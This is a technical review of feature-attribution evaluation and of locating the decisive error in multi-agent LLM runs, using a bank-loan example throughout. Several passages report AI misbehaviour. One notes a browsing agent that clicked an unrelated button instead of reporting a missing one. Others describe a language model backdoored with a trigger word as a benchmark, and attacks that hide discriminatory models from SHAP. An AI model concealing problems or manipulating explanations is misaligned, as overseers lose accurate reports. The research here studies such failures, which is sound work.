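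Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data, in which the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. These two features swapped ranks at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped at a rate of only 2%. On LendingClub data, three correlated pairs showed no instability. In that data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much. The paper's summary calls the ranking of collinear pairs a coin flip, which is true only when the features are about equally important.

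These conditions are common. Of 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose order by attribution score reversed in more than a tenth of the models. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. The datasets come mainly from a benchmark collection, so the figures may be too high for companies that remove redundant columns first. Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

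### What each way out gives up

One option is to rank the features of a single model and accept that its successor may produce a different ranking. This is reasonable if the question is about the model now in use, because that model's dependence on each feature is fixed, even if another training run might have produced a different result.

Caraker and colleagues instead recommend training about 25 models with different random seeds and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, a refined version of this procedure raised ranking stability (where 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data. On California housing data, stability rose only from 0.97 to 0.98.

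An averaged score does not describe any particular model. With the duplicate income columns, A and B each get about half the credit, although each model uses only one of them. Training more models also takes more compute, and 25 may not be enough. For perimeter and area, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals only from 45% to 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50, but probably because the experiment had only 50 models to draw on. Reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models, according to Caraker and colleagues' formula.

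Repeating the SHAP calculation on one model averages out only the random error in the calculation, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the model were retrained. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources of disagreement between scores. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets, and the calculation caused more on larger ones.

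Another option is to report ties. Averages over a limited number of models are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) is stricter and keeps an ordering only if it holds in every good model. This guarantees that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. But a single exception among 1,000 models can remove an ordering, and it is unclear how accurate a model must be to count as good. With neural networks, there may also be too many good models to survey.

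Treating features as tied leaves some pairs unranked. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with features correlated at 0.5, single models reversed the order of a pair 16% of the time. Averaging 25 models reduced this to 3.8% while still ranking all 40 pairs. A method that treated features as tied when their confidence intervals overlapped had a reversal rate of 0.2%, but it ranked only about 22 of the pairs.

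Conditional Shapley values would avoid the impossibility for the two identical income columns, giving them equal scores in either model, just as they gave income and postcode equal shares in the earlier example. But the scores can differ again when the correlation is imperfect. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility returns if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetrical places in the causal structure.

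Scoring correlated features as a group avoids having to choose between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for group scoring on theoretical grounds: scores for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions of one correlated group. For the bank, a group score would correctly show that income matters, but not which column the model uses.

### Acting on the top-ranked feature

Suppose columns A and B come from separate data feeds, and the model in use reads only B. The feed for B breaks and delivers incomes that are too low. Attribution scores averaged over retrained models rank A and B equally, and those for last year's model, which read A, rank A first. Neither ranking helps with today's refusals. The bank should rerun some refused applications with the correct income in B. The model's score will rise, whereas changing A will have no effect.

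The tie is useful, however, when the bank is deciding which feed to maintain over several years, because the next training run may produce a model that reads A. The bank can maintain both feeds, or it can drop one column and retrain so that it knows which feed the model depends on. Dropping an exact copy loses nothing, but dropping a column that is only correlated with the other may discard information that improves predictions.

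In the United States, lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit. If the letter names salary, that may accurately reflect the ranking in the model that made the decision, even though an equally good model would have ranked the applicant's bonus higher. But a higher salary would not necessarily lead to approval. The lender can check this before sending the letter by running the application again with a higher salary.

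## Testing whether attributions are accurate and stable

A lender can check a single score by changing the salary on one application and running the model again. Deciding whether to trust an attribution method across thousands of applications takes broader tests, which measure three separate properties:

| Property | Question | Usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the scores match what the model does when its inputs change? | Deletion and insertion, retraining, models with known answers |
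| Stability | Do the scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed? | Noise, small shifts, retraining with another seed |
| Usefulness | Do people decide better, or find more faults, with the scores than without them? | Experiments with people |

An explanation method that does well on accuracy, stability or readability won't necessarily do well on the other two. If a bank's software gave low income as the reason for every loan refusal, its explanations would be perfectly stable and easy to read, but false for every applicant whose only problem was debt.

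### Removing features in order of importance

The deletion test removes features from an input one at a time, highest score first, and records the output after each step. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds features in the same order to an empty input, such as a grey image. The output should then rise quickly, giving a large area.

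A deletion test uses only the order in which an attribution method ranks the inputs, so it can't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right. On the refused loan application, replacing income with an ordinary value raises the score from 30 to 50, replacing debt as well raises it to 60, and replacing the postcode last leaves it at 60. If the postcode is replaced first, followed by income and debt, the score stays at 30 before rising to 50 and then 60. The test rightly favours the first ranking because the score rises sooner. Shapley values give income and debt 15 points each, while removal effects give them 20 each. Both methods tie income with debt and put the postcode last, so they do equally well on the test.

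The test also favours methods that resemble it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies the test to language models by removing 5% of the tokens at a time. The paper notes that if the test measures changes in the model's probabilities, a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory do best, because the method measures the same effect directly.

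A more serious objection is that half-deleted inputs are unnatural, so the result depends on what replaces the missing features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed when they changed only the replacement for the removed pixels.

Even in a linear model, the way the test changes a feature provably affects which attribution method scores best. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, so methods that score features by that product, including integrated gradients and occlusion, get the best possible result. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value, so methods that use the gradient alone score best. Someone could therefore choose the change that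 favors a particular method.

Insertion ranked attribution methods more consistently than deletion did across 11 ways of replacing removed parts of an image, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images unlike any the model had learned from. Every insertion run starts from a blank or scrambled picture, so the test favours methods that make the picture recognisable again in the fewest steps. Deletion gets most of its score from early steps, while the image is still largely intact. None of the usual replacements both removed information and kept the images realistic.

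Researchers can also optimise attributions directly for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this for both curves, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does it for insertion to examine the computation behind a high score. A high score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the label on the altered images, but the model may have used a different internal computation to reach that label on the original photograph.

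### Retraining after removal

One way to handle unnatural inputs is to train a model on them. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and coauthors introduced in 2019, deletes the top-scoring features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the scores identified the important features, the new model should do badly. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing features to delete at random.

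Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that ROAR itself distorts the results. ROAR works only if the original model uses all the helpful information in the data. If the original model uses only column A of the bank's two identical income columns, ROAR deletes A, but the new model learns from B. Accuracy stays the same, so a correct attribution fails the test.

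Their main example is about negative scores. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so features with large negative scores remain, even though they can be very informative. Suppose a bird's wing in a photograph raises the logit for "kite" slightly and the logit for "eagle" a lot. The probability of "kite" falls, so the wing gets a negative score. Once ROAR has deleted the rest of the bird, a new model can learn to recognise kites from the wing.

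The alternative is to keep only the top-scoring features and see how accurate a model can be with them. Cai and colleagues also update only the model's final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small image datasets with 90% of the features deleted, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When the test kept the top features instead, integrated gradients came first every time.

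For larger models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they compared keeping the top features with deleting them. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the two, combined over a range of deletion rates, so higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
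| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected gradients average integrated gradients over many references. On SwinT, a transformer, ordinary integrated gradients were barely distinguishable from a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the path from the reference to the input. This happens for f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature a score of zero, although setting either feature back to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

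The new tests have their own biases. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win, and they treat its win as support for the tests, which is circular. They also delete features by setting them to the reference that integrated gradients uses, which Picard and colleagues showed favours such methods in a linear model. The poor result on SwinT is more convincing because it was unexpected.

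Retraining the whole model can also make a wrong attribution look correct. If a method credits income column B, which the bank's model ignores, a retrained model can learn to use B and predict well. Retraining only the final layer reduces this risk, because the earlier layers still don't use B.

### Models with known answers

Testers can also set up a case where they already know what a correct explanation would show. In 2018, Adebayo and coauthors replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so its explanations should change completely. As Picard and colleagues recount, some methods failed the test because their results depended only on the image. One was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals. Passing the test shows only that a method's scores depend on the weights in some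 way.

A stricter test is to plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether an attribution method finds it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) trained an emotion-recognition model on recordings with added coughs, so that the model came to rely on the coughs. One attribution method located them with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

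That worked because the cough was in the recording being examined. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a small patch on training pictures of sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using a late layer of the network, couldn't reveal the cause because the patch wasn't in the misclassified pictures. The researchers found the cause by tracing which training images had most influenced the prediction.

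*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks built by hand so that each performs one known operation. The table shows mean squared errors on 1,000 test inputs, averaged over five versions of each network. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Operation | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
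| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 0 | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0 | 0.094 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Logical OR | 0 | 3.287 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Gradient × input fails the fourth test because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so a patient's heart rate of zero would get a score of zero. When features cancel, gradients inside the hand-built network drop to zero, so gradient methods miss both features.

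Some of the other errors arise because the benchmark and the methods define a contribution differently. The benchmark mostly derives its correct answers by setting features to a reference value and measuring the effect. By that standard, assigning 15 points to each false figure on the loan application would be wrong by 5, even though 15 is the exact Shapley value. But KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them points to estimation error.

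The benchmark also includes a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. In the version that responded most reliably, removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients does badly on text because a point halfway between two words has no meaning.

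Comparing attributions with the known answers also revealed a software bug. DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, had an error of 62.9 on one test when run through Captum, a popular library. Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and coauthors of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to different choices of reference, path or replacement, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

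The tests also disagree with each other. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. On images, guided backpropagation came first on two of these and last on another. Averaged across methods, the faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would in only 44% of cases. A study that reports only one or two metrics can therefore reach almost any conclusion about some methods, depending on which metrics it uses.

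Expected gradients did well on faithfulness and stability across images, 3D scans and point clouds, and Klein and colleagues recommend them as a starting point. They warn against treating all SHAP methods as equivalent. On images, KernelSHAP's average faithfulness rank was 14.3 out of 17 and DeepLIFT SHAP's was 4.8, though both approximate Shapley values.

Metrics can also agree with each other without being valid. The three metrics for complexity, meaning how hard an explanation is to take in, agreed almost perfectly. But they treat every pixel separately, so a compact highlighted region can score as more complex than scattered dots.

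People can also manipulate scores deliberately. Slack and coauthors hid discriminatory models from SHAP, and Sarpong and Commey also point to attacks that produce almost any attribution map with negligible changes to the prediction. Even if a method does well on ordinary inputs, someone with a reason to cheat can still manipulate its scores.

### Stability

Stability tests change something that shouldn't matter and compare the scores before and after. But if brightening a photograph changes its label from "wolf" to "dog", the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares explanations only when the model's top label stays the same. It tests four attribution methods on four image models, using about 70,000 images from three datasets. The changes were a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, extra brightness,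 noise and heavy compression. Without the filter, the prediction would have differed in up to 99% of the pairs of original and altered images.

That figure is a good reason to filter, but it doesn't show how often ordinary evaluations go wrong. The extreme losses occurred on CIFAR-10 and COCO, where the researchers had not trained the models' final layers, so the predicted labels were arbitrary and changed easily. On ImageNet, which the models had learned, they report that 63.3% of predictions survived. Even this conflicts with their breakdown by type of change. If you take the highest survival rate on any dataset for each of the five changes, the average is only 41%.

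Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every dataset. Its overall score on ImageNet was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. These scores make the weaker methods look more stable than they are, because one of the three parts of each score is a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship. Without the rescaling, the correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for integrated gradients. The 100 highest-scoring values from integrated gradients had an average overlap of 6%.

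Grad-CAM is stable partly because it scores a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, in which small changes to the image tend to disappear. The rotation test compares maps by pixel position, so it can penalize a method whose map correctly follows an object as it turns.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also test duplicated features, successive versions of a model and changes over time. They convert the average change in scores, Δ, into an index, 1/(1 + Δ). A constant explanation gets a perfect 1, but a linear model built from its top features predicted nothing (R² of about 0). Gradient × input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, but a linear model built from its top features had an R² of 0.87. An engineer who relied on a stable but wrong ranking would keep trying to fix the same wrong part.

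The comparison of established methods deserves less weight. One method has no drift by construction, and random scores drifted less over time than integrated gradients on all three datasets in the main comparison. The results also include a negative drift for SHAP, which is impossible because drift is an average of distances.

### Whether people benefit

The evidence that attributions help people find faults is mixed. When Ribeiro and coauthors introduced LIME in 2016, they showed 27 students a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The study had no control group, and snow is easy to recognise once a picture highlights it.

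*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested whether attribution methods help find defects in models. The methods could reveal a model's reliance on image backgrounds, but they couldn't reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Study participants failed to spot defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

More faithful explanations don't automatically help either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people wavy line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A small peak or valley determined the class, and a heatmap showed where it was. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more. The experimenters moved the highlighted region so that it covered a set proportion of the real one:

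| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, and the bottom two were nearly the same. Even with perfect overlap, some people did very well while others stayed near chance. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is right.

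An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, but not what the model detected there. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that these maps didn't help people understand image models when the important regions looked similar across classes, however faithful the maps were.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' April 2026 audit of eight Shapley versions is the most direct comparison of standard metrics with benefits to users. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of fraud, credit, income and maternal health cases. They saw a model's risk score and, except in control cases, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. For each case, they chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

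No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Three versions raised confidence substantially, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. For several of the other versions, the increase was small or uncertain, although the audit's summary describes it as consistent. People are more likely to approve a model's mistakes when their confidence rises but their accuracy doesn't.

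Standard metrics didn't predict these results. The version that replaces absent features with zero had the best deletion score, but participants found it the most confusing. The version with the best insertion score was also confusing. The clearest version, which draws each absent feature separately from the data, had unremarkable scores on both tests. Sparser explanations, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

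### Checks before relying on a ranking

An engineer about to pay for a repair because of a ranking can run several of these tests cheaply:

1. Run the software on a linear model. The correct scores are easy to calculate by hand, so an error like the one in Captum will show up.
2. Plant the suspected fault. The bank could corrupt the income on 200 approved applications and count how often income ranks first among those the model now refuses.
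3. Compare the ranking with random orders in a deletion test, using at least two replacement values. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared its rankings with random ones on 30 series. The attribution order damaged the forecasts much faster, and the result held for all five random seeds. Random order is a low bar, so the bank should also try one fixed ranking for every applicant.
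4. Recompute the scores with new random seeds and after small, harmless changes to the input. Report separately how many cases changed decision.
5. Rerun the affected cases with the top-ranked feature repaired, then with each of the next few repaired instead. If one of them recovers more of the wrong decisions, investigate that one first, whatever its rank.

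## Locating responsibility for a failure in a system of several components

An attribution score can show that a wrong figure contributed to a refusal without showing where the figure came from. An engineer has to find the component that produced it before repairing anything.

Suppose the bank has added a language model that writes letters to refused applicants. The bank refuses an applicant with ordinary income and debts, who should score 60. The table shows what happened at each step and how often each component made a mistake in the bank's last 100 wrongful refusals.

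| Step | Component | What happened in this run | Mistakes in 100 wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document reader | Read the income correctly but misspelt the employer's name | 35 |
| 2 | Lookup tool | Attached another person's debts | 50 |
| 3 | Scoring model | Gave a score of 50, which is correct for those figures | 10 |
| 4 | Letter writer | Told the applicant that their debts were too high | 90 |

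The document reader made the first error, getting the employer's name wrong, but the scoring model doesn't use that name, so correcting it would leave the score at 50. The letter writer makes errors most often in failed runs because it repeats any false information it receives, but correcting the letter would not change the decision either. If the lookup tool had returned the right debts, the score would have been 60 and the bank would have approved the loan, so the lookup tool made the decisive error.

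A decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn a failed run into a success. Let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, and let R(τ, t) be the run that results from correcting step t of run τ and repeating everything after it. For a failed run, the decisive step is

t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1 }

This is a claim about what would have happened, so a log of what did happen can suggest the answer but cannot confirm it.

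The fault may also be older than the run. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates a fault's origin from its activation, its first visible deviation, its later symptoms and the final failure. If a clerk merged two customers' records in March, nothing would go wrong until the lookup tool fetched the merged record, and the first visible sign might be the letter.

### Counting failed consistency checks

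The bank could fill in the last column of the table only because someone had worked out which outputs were wrong. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a way to count faults without knowing the correct answers. The method runs a system on an input and on an altered copy, then checks whether each component's output stays consistent. The paper's main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects in a camera image and passes signs and signals to specialised classifiers. Adding fog to the image should not change the speed limit a classifier reads from a sign.

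A component fails if it breaks any of its checks. Its failure contribution is

FCᵢ = (runs in which component i and the system both fail) / (runs in which the system fails)

and its normalised score is αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σⱼ FCⱼ, so the normalised scores add up to 1. Applied to the mistakes in the bank's 100 refusals, the formula gives the letter writer 0.49 (0.90 out of a total of 1.85) and the lookup tool 0.27. An engineer who followed this ranking would start with the component whose repair would reverse no refusals.

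SETA's definition of system failure makes the problem worse. The system fails whenever any component fails its own check, whether or not the final output suffers. Every failure of component i is therefore a system failure, so FCᵢ is the component's failure rate divided by a number that is the same for all components and cancels out when the scores are normalised. As a result, the formula ranks components only by how often they are inconsistent, regardless of whether the inconsistency did any harm. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores measure correlation, not causation.

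The checks also miss some errors. A lookup tool that retrieves the same wrong person's debts both times passes because its results are consistent. In the railway system, the detector's checks forbid new detections in the altered image but allow existing ones to disappear, so a detector that misses a signal in fog passes. If the run counts as a failure for some other reason, the published algorithm adds a point to the signal classifier, which never ran because it had nothing to classify.

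In the railway test, only the detector and two of the five classifiers ran. These are the printed normalised scores for four of the ten kinds of image damage:

| Component | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Sum** | **0.10** | **0.38** | **0.85** | **1.05** |

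Each column should add up to 1, but the sums for the ten kinds of damage range from 0.10 to 1.05, so the printed figures cannot be the scores the formula defines. The three components rank in the same order in every column, which is a reason to inspect the detector first, but the sizes of the scores have no clear meaning.

A separate test used three image classifiers that work side by side. SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points, but it wrongly ranked a custom network (80.0% accurate) below VGG16, which was slightly less accurate (79.8%) and should have been last. The test also provides little evidence about chains of components, because none of the three classifiers depends on another.

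### Searching a log for the decisive error

Most recent research looks for the decisive error in a single run of a multi-agent system. Such a system divides a task among several agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching the web or running code. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 such systems. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically built systems and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents.

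Several annotators read each log independently, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled disagreements by discussion. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the dataset defines a decisive error by what correcting it would change, but that the annotators worked only from the logs, without correcting the step and rerunning the system.

The dataset came with three ways of prompting a language model to do the same job:

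- **All-at-once** gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- **Step-by-step** shows the log one step at a time and asks whether the decisive error has occurred yet.
- **Binary search** asks which half of the log contains the error, and keeps halving until one step is left.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original all-at-once prompt named the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of runs but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Step-by-step reading was better at finding the right step. On the hand-built system, even a hybrid method found only 12.28% of the right steps.

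Some of this difficulty came from the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built system's steps rose from 6% to 24% when it also had the correct answer to the task.

#### Influence graphs

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) reported much better results by reorganising the log before searching it. A language model groups the steps into actions, records what each one received and produced, and links actions wherever a later one reused part of an earlier one's work. A second model checks the resulting graph against the log and requests corrections, for up to three rounds. A third model starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier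 action only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

For the bank's trace, the graph would link the debts to the score and the score to the letter. The model would work back from the letter to the lookup tool and stop there, because nothing earlier explains the wrong debts. The misspelling of the employer's name would have no link to the refusal.

The next table compares this method with the all-at-once prompt. Both used the same model, Opus-5, without access to the correct answers.

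| Method | Agent, automatically built | Step, automatically built | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the progress since 2025 has come from better models, because the old prompt alone now finds 46.4% of the responsible steps in automatically built systems. Adding the graph raises this by 8.8 points to 55.2%. The best earlier result was 51.6%, a difference of only four or five of the 125 runs tested. The method's wrong answers are often close, and 84% of all its answers are within three steps of the labeled step. This can save an engineer a lot of reading, but it isn't accurate enough to start an automatic repair.

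On the hand-built system, 29.3% is 17 of 58 runs, which only ties two earlier methods. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), which ranks actions by how suspicious they look across repeated runs, reached 41.4% there, but with access to the correct answers. The hand-built system's runs average 28.8 model calls, compared with 9.6 for the automatically built systems. Longer runs make errors harder to trace because early errors have more time to produce misleading symptoms. In a test with an older model, Sonnet-4, reading the raw log found 10.8% of the errors at step 5 or later in automatically built systems, while the graph method found 40.5%.

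### Whether there is a single culprit

A failed run may have no decisive error, or several. With both figures wrong, the original refused application has no decisive error at a pass mark of 60, because correcting only one figure would not change the result. At a pass mark of 40, correcting either figure is enough, so there are two candidates. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention and chooses the earliest step that qualifies. In the bank's system, that would hold the document reader responsible only because it runs before the lookup tool.

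Real logs have the same problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 runs in Who&When that come from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. They considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In nine runs, the system had made several attempts with different plans, each of which could fail in its own way.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one case, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
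- In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step.

These uncertain labels affect measured accuracy. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%, respectively. The review covers few runs, and the reviewers were proposing an alternative to such labels, but the original annotators also reported uncertainty about 15% to 30% of cases. A method that scores 29.3% against these labels may therefore find plausible errors more often than its score suggests.

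One response is to accept more than one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a set of steps, each with a reason to consider it a cause of the failure. This suits an engineer who wants a list of possible repairs, though a long enough list will always include the right step. Most newer methods still look for a single answer, including *CoLFA* and *RecordRoute*, both from November 2026.

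Researchers also disagree about what "decisive" means. Chen and colleagues use the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's definition, the agent that invented the fact is responsible, because correcting its error would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. The bank might reasonably want both answers, since it could repair either component. However, a method that gives the right answer for this run on one benchmark would be wrong on the other.

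### Editing the suspected step and running the system again

Ma and colleagues treat a suspected error as a hypothesis to test. Their system, DoVer, works as follows:

1. It divides the log into attempts, each of which begins when the system makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and gives a reason.
3. The model rewrites the plan, or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent, to correct the suspected error.
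4. DoVer restores the system's saved state at that step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times, because language models can respond differently to the same input.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no further progress, it counts the hypothesis as refuted. If the agents make real progress but don't succeed, it counts the hypothesis as partly confirmed. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

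The table gives the results for Magentic-One on two sets of research tasks, and for another system on GSMPlus, a set of maths problems.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
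| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer recovered 18% to 28% of the edited attempts on research tasks and 49% on maths problems. It confirmed or refuted between 29% and 59% of the hypotheses, with the lowest proportion on the hardest tasks. These rates exclude failures for which DoVer never proposed an edit. On GSMPlus, it proposed none for 73 of the 214 failed problems, so 49% is not the proportion of all failures that it repaired.

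For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods that respond to the final answer instead of returning to an earlier step. One critiques and rewrites the answer, and the other gives the agents a critique and lets them run for another round. Neither recovered any of the 26 failed runs on GAIA tasks across all levels. This is good evidence for intervening before a run has gone far wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the edit, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. A rerun from the same saved state with no edit would be a more informative comparison.

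A successful edit also doesn't prove that the suspected step contained the original mistake, because a better instruction can help the agents work around a fault somewhere else. A bad edit at the right step can make a correct hypothesis look false. DoVer tests whether a particular change makes a failed run succeed, which is often what an engineer most needs to know.

Ma and colleagues also examined the inconclusive cases and found that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files. No rewritten instruction could make up for these gaps. After the team added the scrolling tool and revised the PDF handling, DoVer solved three runs that had been inconclusive. The log showed only a series of bad steps, but the right repair was to improve the agent's abilities.

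### Creating labels by replay and by planting errors

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to label failed runs on a large scale. Starting from the first step of a run, the software asks a language model to correct one step, then reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the software restores the original step and tries the next one. It labels the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed as responsible for the failure.

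This comes much closer to the definition of a decisive error than reading a log does, but it can place the error too early. The model that writes the corrections is given the right answer to the task and told not to reveal the full solution. Even so, a hint added at a harmless early step could make the run succeed, and the search would stop there.

Luck can also make a harmless step appear decisive, because the published procedure reruns each step only once. Suppose a rerun has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding even when the correction makes no difference. If ten harmless steps precede the real error, the chance that at least one of them appears decisive is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Rerunning each step several times, with and without the correction, would make this mistake much less likely.

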